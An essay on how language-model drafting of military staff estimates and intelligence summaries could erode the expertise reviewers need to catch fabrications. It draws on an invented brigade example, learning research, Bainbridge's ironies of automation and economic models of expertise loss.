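# AI drafting and the loss of independent expertise among military and intelligence reviewers

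## How staff drafts are written and reviewed, and what AI drafting changes

A military staff consists of officers and enlisted specialists who collect information for a commander, work out what it means and write it up. Junior members write many of the first drafts, and more senior ones check them before they reach the commander. Intelligence agencies work in much the same way, with analysts drafting for policymakers. Most reviewers once wrote drafts themselves, and armed forces have long counted on that experience to teach reviewers the subject.

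Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can now write these drafts in seconds. Their drafts sometimes contain fabrications, often called hallucinations, which are false statements, sources, figures or events presented as fact. A reviewer has to catch these before the draft goes to a commander or policymaker, but officers and analysts who have never done the work unaided may not know enough to notice them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on military staff, so the argument relies on evidence from neighbouring fields and an understanding of what drafting involves.

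### What staffs write and who checks it

An estimate is a reasoned judgment of a situation, an enemy or a course of action, written to support a decision. Each staff section (intelligence, operations, logistics and so on) keeps a running estimate and updates it as reports arrive, so that the commander can tell whether the current operation is on course and whether the next one is feasible. Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), an article by four authors from the Army's Mission Command Training Program, lists the contents that doctrine prescribes: facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units two levels down, enemy activity and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks. The article compares the estimate to adding two, four and three, where those numbers are the facts. The commander needs the total,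 nine, but the staff member must be able to produce the numbers behind it when asked.

An intelligence summary is shorter and narrower. It covers what the enemy did over a set period, often the last 24 hours, and usually what the enemy will probably do next. A staff paper, written at a headquarters, sets out a problem in a few pages and recommends a decision. The Pentagon calls the people who write them action officers. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, divides their work into five stages: a requirement arises, someone assigns it, the action officer analyses the problem, a paper or briefing is produced, and someone follows it through.

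In a battalion or brigade, the intelligence officer (the S-2; at division and corps, the G-2) is responsible for what the intelligence section produces. Typically a lieutenant or junior analyst writes the draft, a captain or senior sergeant reviews it, and the S-2 signs it off and briefs the commander. The U.S. Army's intelligence analysis manual, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), tells analysts to be ready to explain and justify their conclusions to the commander and staff. Much of the teaching happens when a reviewer asks how the drafter knows something and the drafter goes back to the reports to improve the next draft. The idea that writing estimates develops a staff is old. *The Relevance of the Commander's Estimate to The Army*, an Army study, uses the creation of the Prussian General Staff to argue that the commander's estimate can develop the culture of tactical units.

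It is less clear how well this apprenticeship works in practice. In *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (The Company Leader, 2022), an officer described how daunting a blank estimate form is to a beginner and admitted to struggling with running estimates for years. The Small Wars Journal article opens with the complaint that commanders often leave meetings without the knowledge they need, partly because junior staff do not know the context of the operation. These problems existed when people wrote their own drafts, so any loss from AI drafting would start from a level that was not especially high.

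### One summary, written twice

In an invented case, a brigade holds the west bank of a river, and four reports reach its intelligence section overnight. A patrol saw six armoured vehicles and a bridging truck near a ford at 02:10. A drone photographed eleven vehicles under nets in a wood four kilometres to the east at 05:30. A local driver told an interviewer that a fuel delivery went to a nearby farm the previous afternoon. A signals team detected a radio of a type the enemy's artillery uses. The summary is due at 07:00.

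The U.S. Army manual divides analysis into four steps: screen, analyze, integrate and produce. The lieutenant screens the reports and keeps the one about fuel, though it rests on one person's word. To analyze them, the lieutenant puts all four on a map and sees that the six vehicles at the ford had more than three hours to reach the wood. They may have been counted twice, so the enemy may have eleven vehicles in the area rather than seventeen. To integrate the reports with what the section already knows, the lieutenant checks the file on the enemy's equipment and finds that a regiment of this kind has very few bridging trucks, which makes one at the ford important. To produce the written report, the lieutenant judges that the enemy will probably try to cross within 48 hours, and has to choose between writing "probably" and "very probably".

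The captain reads the draft and asks why it says 48 hours. The lieutenant has no good answer, goes back to the fuel report, and rewrites the paragraph. The S-2 strikes out one sentence and signs. After some months of this, the lieutenant knows the enemy's equipment tables from memory and has a sense of how fast things move.

Suppose that on the same morning the lieutenant pastes the four reports and yesterday's summary into a language model and asks for a new summary in the brigade's format. The model returns a clean page in under a minute. The lieutenant reads it, corrects a place name and sends it on. Nobody has decided which reports matter, plotted them, compared the times, looked up the bridging trucks or hesitated over "probably". The captain may still ask about the 48 hours, but the lieutenant would be defending a judgment without having made it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and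 colleagues, 2026) relays a similar hospital case, in which a second-year resident turns in a "flawless" AI-generated note and then struggles to explain the reasoning behind it.

With an AI model, a lieutenant can produce a draft without first thinking the problem through, and a 07:00 deadline is a reason to do so. A conscientious lieutenant could still do all the thinking first and use the model only to write it up.

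Suppose the model's page contains two fabrications. One is that the patrol counted sixteen vehicles at the ford, when the patrol's report gives six. A reviewer can catch this mistake without knowing anything about the enemy, but needs the habit of opening the report. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that habit.

The other fabrication is the background claim that the bridging trucks belong to an engineer unit that drove up overnight from its garrison 340 kilometres away. None of the four reports mentions a garrison, so none of them contradicts the claim. A reviewer who has planned road moves will work out that heavy trucks would have had to average about 38 kilometres an hour on back roads for all nine hours of darkness, without lights or a halt. That is hard to believe, so the reviewer will ask where the claim came from. A reviewer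 who has never planned a move will see nothing wrong with the distance. Reviewers also need expertise to notice that a draft mentions a regiment the enemy disbanded two years ago, or dates a river-crossing exercise to the flood season.

How much these two cases differ depends on the unit's rules. If every sentence had to carry a report number, a clerk could catch the garrison sentence because it would lack one. But good summaries include a lot of background that doesn't come from that night's reports, and nobody can trace all of it before 07:00. Some errors would also pass a source check. If a draft added the patrol's six vehicles to the drone's eleven and reported seventeen, the six and the eleven would both match their sources.

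The U.S. Army manual already requires complete familiarity with the enemy's capabilities, doctrine and operations. It treats that knowledge, together with sound technique and an understanding of the limits of collection, as the best chance of detecting deception. A model's fabrication differs from an enemy's deception, but the reviewer can test for it in a similar way, by checking whether the material fits what they know. The manual also cautions that ample information and extensive expertise do not guarantee accurate conclusions.

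### How widely US military staff use generative AI

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War, opened its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. It began with a version of Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. Staff have been under open pressure to use it. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce at the launch, "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day." A battle rhythm is a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings and reports.

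The most detailed recent figures come from James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense. He told a conference on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

A much larger figure, 1.5 million daily users, has circulated since June. It appears in Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The number comes from a talk on 12 June by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes him as saying that one and a half million people were "using AI every day".

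Michael's figure of 1.5 million was almost certainly the total number of people who had ever used the platform. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users two months after the launch. In April an official put the number at 1.2 million "discrete users", according to DefenseScoop (2026). On 23 June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office wrote in a release on its policy search tool that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). By 31 August the department's count of unique users since launch had passed 1.7 million, according to MeriTalk. Michael's figure fits that series. If it were a daily figure, more than nine in ten of the people who had ever logged in would have been using the platform every day, and about two-thirds of those daily users would have stopped using it daily by September.

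In the same week as Mazol's talk, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that figure from a top defense official. This conflicts with the total of 1.7 million people who had ever used the platform. Unless several hundred thousand people joined within days, the two officials were counting different things or one of them was wrong. The 1.7 million figure is safer because the August announcement supports it.

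These counts cover civilians and contractors as well as troops, and none of them measures how many estimates or intelligence summaries a model drafted. In the June talk, Michael's examples were job descriptions and an annual report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Michael said that this level of use concerned "the average employee" and not the warfighters in Central Command. It is unknown how much anyone learned in the 195 hours saved, though some of that time surely went to copying and chasing signatures. GenAI.mil also runs on an unclassified network, while much intelligence writing happens on secret and top-secret ones. Mazol said the department would extend the models to those networks too. The figures make it very likely that models draft many staff papers, but they don't show how widely models are used in intelligence work.

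SCSP's *How AI Will Transform the Army Workforce* estimates that current AI could take over about 47 percent of an intelligence officer's daily work, compared with 25 percent of an infantry officer's. SCSP, a Washington policy institute, matched 131 Army officer specialties to civilian occupations in a government database. The tasks it used come from descriptions of private-sector jobs, and SCSP asks readers to treat the results as a hypothesis.

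### Deskilling and never-skilling

The S-2 in the invented brigade wrote summaries by hand for years. If the S-2 now leaves them to a model and gets worse at writing them, that is deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. The lieutenant arrived after the model and has not yet learned the skill. The risk for the lieutenant is never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill at all because a tool did the work from the start. Both terms come up often in medical education, and Tsim and colleagues distinguish them the same way. They add mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed version of the skill that passes for real learning.

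Deskilling is fairly easy to measure, at least in principle, by testing the S-2 without the AI and comparing the result with the S-2's own earlier work. The lieutenant has no earlier work to compare, so a poor score might reflect reliance on the AI, weak schooling, or inexperience. Telling these apart would require either a second group of lieutenants from the same intake who drafted without the AI, preferably chosen at random, or scores from earlier intakes on the same test.

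Ordinary work will not reveal the problem either, because the brigade judges the summaries, and the summaries look fine. A captain who learned the trade before AI drafting will catch the faulty sentence about the garrison. The gap in expertise will show when the lieutenant, who learned with AI, becomes the captain and has to catch such errors.

Studies of experienced doctors or pilots who stopped practising a skill measure deskilling. Applying their findings to lieutenants requires assuming that people who never built a skill are at least as badly off as people who let one fade. Such studies don't test that assumption, though it sounds reasonable.

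### The four-link argument

The worry about reviewers is really a chain of four claims:

1. AI drafts displace unaided practice, meaning that junior staff stop doing the whole task, from sources to finished text, without AI help.
2. That practice builds knowledge of the subject.
3. The knowledge catches fabrications.
4. Nothing else makes up for its loss.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. Each claim can also be partly true, since people can practice less without stopping and a knowledgeable reviewer can catch some fabrications and miss others.

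Whether AI drafts displace practice depends on how staff work in offices and headquarters. Usage figures, surveys and the warnings of officers and analysts provide some evidence, but a login count cannot show whether a lieutenant plotted the reports before opening the chatbot. Saving time with AI does not necessarily reduce practice either. SCSP recommends using every hour that AI frees for training and warfighting, and a unit that did so might get more unaided practice than before.

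The relevant evidence on whether practice builds knowledge comes from learning theory, experiments in which people learn with AI and then take a test without it, and long-run records from schools and offices. Records of doctors, pilots and naval officers are mostly evidence on a related question, whether trained people keep a skill they have stopped using.

Testing whether knowledge helps reviewers catch fabrications requires a different kind of study, in which researchers plant errors in AI output and compare how often people with more and less knowledge notice them. Experts might do no better than novices if both are in a hurry, or if most fabrications are like the sixteen vehicles at the ford, which anyone can check against the source.

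The last claim is the easiest to refute, because one good substitute would disprove it. Candidates include the schools and staff colleges of professional military education, regular drills without AI, software that links each sentence to a report, a second AI model that checks the first, and AI models that fabricate so rarely that a less knowledgeable reviewer is good enough. Trials of training methods test some of these. Models of how an organisation runs short of experienced reviewers also account for timing, which matters because if a substitute arrived after the last captains trained without AI had left, nobody would be qualified to confirm that it works.

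## Theories of how practice builds the ability to check

Psychologists have good evidence that people remember material better when they had to produce part of it themselves. This is narrower than the claim that unaided practice builds knowledge, which most people who learned a trade by doing it take for granted. A well-supported opposing theory holds that beginners often learn more from studying good finished work than from struggling to produce their own, and a language model can readily supply finished work.

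### Why producing something teaches more than reading it

In a classic memory experiment, some people read the words WINTER and SNOW. Others see WINTER and an S followed by blanks, and have to complete the word. Those who complete it remember it better later, which psychologists call the generation effect. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues reviewed 310 experiments on this effect in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*.

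Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, pooled studies that used whole texts, which are closer to an intelligence summary than single words are. The studies compared people who read a text with people who had to reconstruct it. Those who reconstructed it learned more, by 0.41 standard deviations, which puts the average person in that group ahead of about two-thirds of the readers. Extra time doesn't seem to explain this, because the advantage was no smaller in studies that limited how long people could spend. The estimate may be somewhat inflated, since one check for missing unfavourable studies cut it to 0.28, but another found no sign of a problem.

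Participants in these studies reconstructed texts through tasks such as filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences back in order, but they didn't compose anything themselves. Unscrambling a factual text is probably the closest of these tasks to a lieutenant's work, because it forces people to work out how the facts relate. It gave a much larger advantage (0.77) than filling in letters did (0.23).

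The advantage nearly disappeared, however, for texts of more than 900 words (twelve estimates) and when the final test asked people to verify statements or choose an answer (five estimates). Those are few estimates, but the results matter because a reviewer's job looks a lot like verifying statements. Still, a reviewer who doubts the sentence about the distant garrison has to think of road speeds without any prompt from the page. That is closer to free recall, where Schindler and Richter found the largest advantage (0.60).

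Drafting also makes people retrieve what they already know. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read two short passages, then reread one and write down whatever they could remember of the other, without any feedback. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81 percent of the passage they had reread and 75 percent of the other. Those tested a week later recalled only 42 percent of the passage they had reread, but 56 percent of the one they had practised recalling.

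In a follow-up, one group read a passage about 14 times, while another read it three or four times and then tried three times to recall it. After a week, the rereaders remembered 40 percent of the passage and the recall group 61 percent. The rereaders had been more confident that they would remember it.

A lieutenant who writes up the overnight reports has to recall or look up how many bridging trucks a regiment owns. Reading a model's summary is more like rereading, and may produce the same misplaced confidence. But the students in the study were trying to remember passages of fewer than 300 words, which is much easier than judging whether a new passage is true.

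The result after five minutes is an example of a general problem for supervisors, who can see how well trainees perform during training but not how much they will retain. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes this performance from learning, the lasting change that training is supposed to produce. Trainees who cram usually perform better during training but learn less than those who spread their practice out, and trainees often learn the most under the conditions that cause the most errors. A good AI-drafted summary is performance in this sense, so the captain can infer little from it about what the lieutenant has learned.

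Soderstrom and Bjork also describe learning without any visible practice. In their example, someone who rides the bus to work every day has learned the route by the time they need to drive it. A lieutenant who reads a good summary every morning for a year may pick up a fair amount about the enemy in the same way. The evidence for generation and retrieval shows that reading teaches less than producing, but not that it teaches nothing.

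Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, sort what learners do, including how they read and write, into four modes. They predict that people learn most in the interactive mode, followed by the constructive, active and passive modes. Learners are in the constructive mode when they produce ideas that go beyond the material. The table gives some of their examples for reading a text, with rough equivalents from the brigade.

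| Mode | Example from Chi and Wylie | Equivalent in the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Reading silently | Reading the model's summary and sending it on |
| Active | Underlining, or summarising by copying and deleting | Pasting sentences from the four reports into the brigade's format |
| Constructive | Integrating several texts | Working out that the patrol and the drone may have seen the same vehicles |
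| Interactive | Asking and answering questions with a partner | Defending the 48 hours to the captain |

Chi and Wylie support the order with laboratory and classroom studies of note taking, concept mapping and self-explaining. They treat the mode of engagement as separate from the task, which complicates the case against AI drafts. Many summaries written without AI are cut and pasted from their sources, which counts only as active. A lieutenant who reads the model's draft and then works out on paper why the enemy would need 48 hours is being constructive. If ICAP is right, the lieutenant learns less when an AI draft replaces constructive work, and the 07:00 deadline makes that likely but not inevitable.

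### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known argument that automation undermines its own supervisors comes from Bainbridge (1983). *Ironies of Automation* deals mainly with industrial plants, where engineers were replacing manual control with computers. The designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed. Both jobs require the operator to know how the process behaves.

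Bainbridge argued that the knowledge operators need to monitor automation "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", and that people can quickly recall only what they use often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises would not be enough, because operators would not understand much of it or remember it when they needed it. Automation therefore removes the practice that its human monitors depend on.

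The loss of expertise does not show at first. The people who monitored the early automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Similarly, captains who learned to write summaries before AI drafting bring skills to reviewing that later captains may not develop.

Bainbridge observed that plants sometimes tried to keep operators alert by making them fill in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A captain can likewise initial a page without taking it in. Bainbridge also wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant from a display so clear that they could absorb it without thinking. A well-written AI summary might have the same drawback.

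Bainbridge argued that even a skilled monitor may struggle. If a computer uses more factors than a person can consider, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them, and the monitor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A language model trained on far more text about foreign equipment than any captain has read poses a similar difficulty. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the largest investment in training, because its operators would rarely have to step in and so would get less practice than operators who respond to alarms all day.

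Bainbridge supported the argument with scattered studies, and the remark about later generations of operators reports a worry rather than a measurement. Plant work also differs from staff work. A plant operator may have minutes to act, and some of the skills are physical. A reviewer can often look things up or telephone someone, and Bainbridge concluded that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The time pressure on a reviewer whose summary is due at 07:00 falls somewhere between these two cases.

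Researchers on AI oversight still rely on the idea that monitors need knowledge and skill to catch errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and whether the overseer can do anything effective about them. They list knowledge and skills among the things that must suit the oversight task. Bainbridge thought the harder problem was where future monitors would acquire them.

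### Worked examples and the expertise reversal

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) make a nearly absolute case for practice in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They argue that people acquire a capacity by attempting, failing and revising, and that seeing the finished product is no substitute. They write that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings or to prove theorems by reading completed proofs. They do not test this claim, and decades of research on teaching suggests the opposite for beginners.

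That research belongs to cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold and use only a small amount of information in working memory at once. A beginner solving a problem has to keep track of the goal, the facts and several possible moves while searching for a solution. The search can take up all the available capacity, so the beginner may reach the right answer without learning how to handle the next problem of the same type. A worked example sets out the problem, the steps and the solution, which removes the search and lets the beginner concentrate on why each step follows from the one before.

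A lieutenant's first week fits this description well. Besides the four reports, the lieutenant has to manage the brigade's format, the enemy's equipment and the difference between "probably" and "very probably", all of which are new. The officer who found a blank estimate form so daunting may have been overloaded in this way.

The evidence is substantial. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, in a meta-analysis that Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes for teachers. Students with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching that gave them a lot of support than from teaching that gave them little. (Support here is a broader category than worked examples.)

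According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, a technique that spares a beginner's working memory can stop helping people who know more, and may even hold them back. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. People who could already have solved the problem themselves have to spend effort fitting someone else's solution to what they know.

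If cognitive load theory applies to staff work, much of the worry about junior staff focuses on the wrong stage of their training. Writing summaries from scratch may be a slow way to learn in the first months, and the old apprenticeship may have worked largely because captains' corrections gave lieutenants good examples to study. A lieutenant who carefully studied 200 good summaries could plausibly end up knowing more than one who spent the same time writing 40. In that case, banning AI drafts for beginners would make their training worse.

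But the theory does not support a lieutenant's relying on AI drafts indefinitely. Teachers who use worked examples well withdraw them as the student improves, for instance by leaving out the last step and then the last two. A model on the brigade's network still produces a complete draft on the four-hundredth morning. By then the lieutenant would learn more from attempting the whole summary, but has less reason than ever to do so.

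How far these results extend to intelligence work is also uncertain. Much of the research on worked examples comes from mathematics and science, where a problem has a right answer and a standard method for reaching it. In intelligence work, however, two competent officers can read the same reports and disagree about whether the enemy will cross a river.

### When an AI draft could serve as a worked example

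The model's page for the invented brigade includes the judgment that the enemy will probably cross within 48 hours, but not why the fuel report counted for so much or why eleven vehicles is a safer figure than seventeen. A lieutenant would need to see those steps to learn from the page as a worked example.

A model can write out the steps on request. Richardson and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning is a partial and unreliable record of how it reached its answer. This is a serious defect for anyone auditing the model, but perhaps a minor one for a student. A textbook solution doesn't record how its author first solved the problem either, and students learn from it as long as each step is sound. The lieutenant also has to study the steps, not just correct a place name and send the page to the captain. Ideally, the lieutenant would explain each step before reading on.

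Reviewers may still learn from a draft that contains errors, provided someone finds them. Teachers sometimes use wrong solutions on purpose. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) pooled 177 results from 42 papers that compared such examples with correct ones or with problem solving. It found that students learned more from erroneous examples when they also got an explanation of the error, or a prompt to explain it themselves, than when they got neither.

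A teacher who plants an error knows where it is, but when a model fabricates the 340-kilometre drive from the garrison, nobody in the section may know that anything is wrong. The lieutenant then learns from the draft that heavy trucks can cover that distance on back roads in one night, and might also learn to add the patrol's vehicle count to the drone's without comparing the times. Tsim and colleagues warn about this kind of mis-skilling. It could be worse than learning nothing, because the lieutenant will later apply the false rules to other people's drafts.

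The best teaching material would therefore be an AI draft that an experienced officer has corrected, with the reason beside each change. Preparing these drafts takes up the time of the captains and S-2s whom AI drafting was supposed to relieve, and a brigade can do it only while it still has people who can spot the errors.

### Verification Learning Theory

Both sides of the argument compare writing a draft with reading one, but reviewers check drafts, and checking might itself be a form of practice. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a preprint published in October, sets out a mathematical model of checking as practice. The model grew partly out of experiments in which people did better with AI help but no better, or even worse, once that help was removed.

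Trattner considers a training exercise in which a person judges whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI assistant offering its own verdict, and then reads a correct explanation from a separate source. In one example, the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgment, because the trial studied the wrong people. A person can get this right by accepting the assistant's verdict without reading the evidence, but one who compares the people in the trial with those in the claim, which Trattner calls a check, also practises a rule that works on other topics.

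The model begins with how reliable the person thinks the assistant is:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the assistant's stated reliability, n is the number of its outputs the person has seen, m is how many of them proved right, and κ is the number of outputs the person treats the stated figure as equivalent to. Suppose the lieutenant hears that a model is right 90 percent of the time and gives that statement the weight of ten outputs, so ρ₀ = 0.9 and κ = 10. The next 40 outputs all prove correct. Perceived reliability is now (10 × 0.9 + 40) / (10 + 40) = 49/50, or 0.98, so the lieutenant expects one error in fifty outputs instead of one in ten. If four of the 40 had proved wrong, the figure would still be 0.90.

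Next comes the probability that the person checks. When it is possible to copy the assistant's answer, people check less as they come to trust it more. They check more if they are confident in their own judgment, and less if checking takes a lot of effort. In the simulations, Trattner uses this formula:

probability of checking = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = η₀ + η₁(1 − perceived reliability) + c − ℓ

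The term c stands for self-confidence and ℓ for effort, and both are zero for an average person and an average task. η₀ sets how often people check an assistant they believe is always right, and η₁ sets how strongly doubt increases checking. With η₀ = −2 and η₁ = 12, which are near the middle of the ranges Trattner tried, the lieutenant checks 31 percent of outputs when perceived reliability is 0.90 and 15 percent when it is 0.98. The ranges are assumptions, so only the direction of the change means much.

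Some tasks cannot be done by copying the assistant's verdict. Trattner's example is to ask which change to the evidence would alter the right response. The verdict doesn't contain the answer, so anyone who tries to answer has to make the check, however much they trust the assistant. The captain's question about the 48 hours works similarly, unless the lieutenant passes it on to the model.

In the last part of the model, each check adds a trace of weight 1 to the person's memory of the rule, even if the person got the answer wrong, because the explanation then corrects it. Reading the explanation without checking first adds a much smaller weight, ε, which Trattner sets between 0 and 0.3. The traces fade with time, but last longer if the person spreads the practice out. If they are still strong enough months later, the person is more likely to recognise that the rule applies to a new claim.

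If ε is 0.15, the lieutenant who checks 31 percent of outputs gains an average weight of 0.41 from each one (0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.15). Checking 15 percent lowers the average to 0.28, about a third less. This drop happens only because the model kept being right. Trattner uses the term "accuracy paradox" for the possibility that an assistant that is always right teaches people less about judging for themselves than one they know can err.

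Trattner simulated the model with 1,000 sets of parameter values. The simulated people practised on 24 claims over three weekly sessions and took a test without the assistant 90 days later. When they could copy the answer, they checked 16 percent of claims if they believed the assistant was always right and 57 percent if it sometimes erred. People who had practised with the erring assistant typically scored a modest 3.6 percentage points higher on the later test. Making the check compulsory raised scores by 5.8 points.

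These figures follow from Trattner's assumptions, as Trattner acknowledges in the preprint, and nobody has yet tested the theory on people. The results depend heavily on the size of ε, and research on worked examples is relevant to how large it is. If beginners learn a lot from just reading a good explanation, ε is large and the paradox weakens. At ε = 0.6, the advantage of the erring assistant falls to half a point. Trattner concedes that a small ε is least plausible for novices, so the theory may apply better to a lieutenant in the second year than to one in the first week.

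Another doubtful assumption is that people learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. People who distrust an assistant might also read the evidence more closely. To separate the effect of distrust from the effect of checking, Trattner proposes telling some people that a perfectly accurate assistant makes mistakes, then giving everyone a task that requires the check. If the false warning still improves later judgment, doubt does more than prompt people to check. The test would need about 530 people in each group to be reasonably precise. Trattner has also written a protocol for measuring what people retain from AI-assisted checking.

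Staff work differs most from Trattner's setting in its feedback. The theory assumes a correct explanation after every item, and Trattner explicitly leaves out practice without one and everyday oversight in which errors go unnoticed. A lieutenant may never find out whether a summary was right. If the enemy doesn't cross the river within 48 hours, the judgment may have been wrong, or the enemy may have changed its plans after seeing the brigade's guns move. Uncaught fabrications also look like correct outputs. A lieutenant who missed fabrications in four of the model's 40 summaries would presumably still arrive at 0.98.

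Without feedback, a less accurate model would probably not make reviewers better, since errors that nobody notices can't prompt anyone to check. Reviewers could also lose skill without more fabrications getting through. If a model fabricates something in 10 of every 100 summaries and reviewers catch 60 percent of these, four reach the commander. If a better model fabricates something in only 2 of every 100 and its less practised reviewers catch 40 percent, about one gets through. The better model's advantage would be smaller if the remaining fabrications were mostly like the garrison sentence, which only an experienced reviewer would question.

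## Models of how an organisation runs short of experienced reviewers

A brigade that switches to AI drafts keeps its experienced captains for several years. Recent models from economics and management research describe how a shortage of expertise could build up in the meantime, even if every officer and unit that uses AI has good reasons for doing so.

### A cohort example

Suppose that everyone who joins a force from 2026 onwards learns on AI drafts, and that its reviewers have between 8 and 16 years' service. Until 2034, every reviewer will have learned by unaided practice. The 2026 entrants then start reviewing, and by 2042 all reviewers will have learned on AI drafts. If every intake stayed the same size, half of the reviewers in 2038 would have learned this way. In practice people leave, so officers with 8 years' service outnumber those with 16 and the change comes sooner. If a tenth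 of those remaining in each intake left every year, the share in 2038 would be about 60 percent.

For the first eight years, the force's reviewing would show no sign of a problem, much as in Bainbridge's early automated plants. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls the general pattern capability masking. Managers see plausible AI output, conclude that AI has replaced the skill needed for such work, and cut back on hiring and apprenticeship. Rohde bases this account mostly on research on software development and does not measure how common the pattern is.

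If the force discovered the problem late, fixing it would also take a long time. If it noticed in 2036 and restored unaided practice for that year's entrants, those entrants would not start reviewing until 2044. For the two years before that, the force would have no reviewers who had learned unaided. If retraining captains already in service worked, it would be faster.

All these dates depend on invented figures. The effect would appear in 2030 in a force whose captains start reviewing after four years, and it might be barely noticeable if lieutenants still write half their summaries by hand. The eight-year delay applies only to reviewing, so testing lieutenants without AI could reveal a gap in their skills within a year or two.

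### Fewer novices with the best experts

Expertise can suffer even if novices learn as much as ever from the experts they work for. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Experts differ in skill, which is tacit knowledge that people learn through experience and cannot fully write down. A novice works alongside one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

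Each expert can oversee a fixed amount of routine work, N. Machines do an amount I of it, and the expert takes on N − I novices for the rest. That number is greater than one, and there are only as many novices as experts, so the weakest experts get no novices at all. The best experts pass their methods on to several people while the worst methods die out, which is how skill improves from one generation to the next. In the long run:

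growth per generation = (N − I)^θ

Here θ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. Ide illustrates the model with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. Each working expert then trains 1.7 novices, the top 59 percent of experts train somebody, and skill grows by 30 percent per generation. If machines took over another 0.2 of the work, each working expert would train only 1.5 novices. The novices whom the best experts no longer needed would go to weaker experts, so the top 67 percent would train somebody, and growth would fall to 22 percent.

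Everyone in the model acts sensibly. Machines do routine work better than novices, and Ide proves that a skilled enough expert would choose the machine even if novices worked for free. Novices would benefit from paying to work with a top expert, but they have no savings, and nobody will lend to them because a lender can't verify or repossess knowledge. Output rises when experts start using the machines, but current and future generations together can end up worse off.

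In Ide's model, AI slows improvement but does not reduce the number of experts or their skill. The basic model assumes that a novice learns everything the expert knows however much of the work the machine does, so it leaves out the worry that lieutenants who no longer draft will learn less. The model does raise a separate worry, that a division's best S-2 might need two lieutenants instead of four, and the other two would learn from someone less skilled. The effect reverses if AI saves experts enough supervision time to take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but that evidence comes from civilian hiring.

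Armed forces meet some of the conditions in Ide's model, since an S-2's attention is limited and much of what an S-2 knows is tacit. But a lieutenant's pay depends on rank, and a personnel branch decides who works for whom. The branch could keep sending lieutenants to the best S-2s, which no one in Ide's market has a reason to do, though it would have to know who the best are. Ide assumes that everyone can see how skilled an expert is, and this may become harder when a language model makes every section's summaries look equally good.

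### When juniors stop practising

Lost practice is central to a model of a single firm by Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, a working paper from September that Catrinescu revised in October. It takes its rule for how skill changes from Caosun and Aral's work on individual workers:

change in skill per year = κ × [potential × (1 − share of work given to AI) − current skill]

The constant κ sets how fast people learn and forget. Whatever its value, a person's skill eventually settles at their potential multiplied by the share of work they still do unaided. In Caosun and Aral's main example, a manager who looks about three years ahead has a worker give 25.5 percent of the work to AI, and the worker's skill settles at 74.5 percent of its potential. The worker, looking ten years ahead, would have given AI 13.9 percent and kept 86.1 percent of the skill. Both choices make sense given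 how far ahead each person looks, but the manager will have left before most of the loss occurs.

Catrinescu's firm has two cohorts, juniors and seniors. AI largely covers half of the firm's work at the start, and the other half requires a senior's judgment. New seniors come only from the firm's own juniors, who qualify by practising unaided on work that AI does not cover. Compared with 2022, the rate at which the firm produces seniors is therefore:

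number of juniors × share of their work done unaided × share of work AI does not cover

In the main simulation, these factors fall to about 0.96, 0.43 and 0.87 of their 2022 levels by 2035. Their product is 0.36, so the firm produces seniors at just over a third of the 2022 rate. Almost all of the fall comes from juniors handing their work to AI. From 2032, the firm has fewer seniors than it needs. Work that nobody can do properly makes up 1.5 percent of the total in 2035 and 9 percent in 2050.

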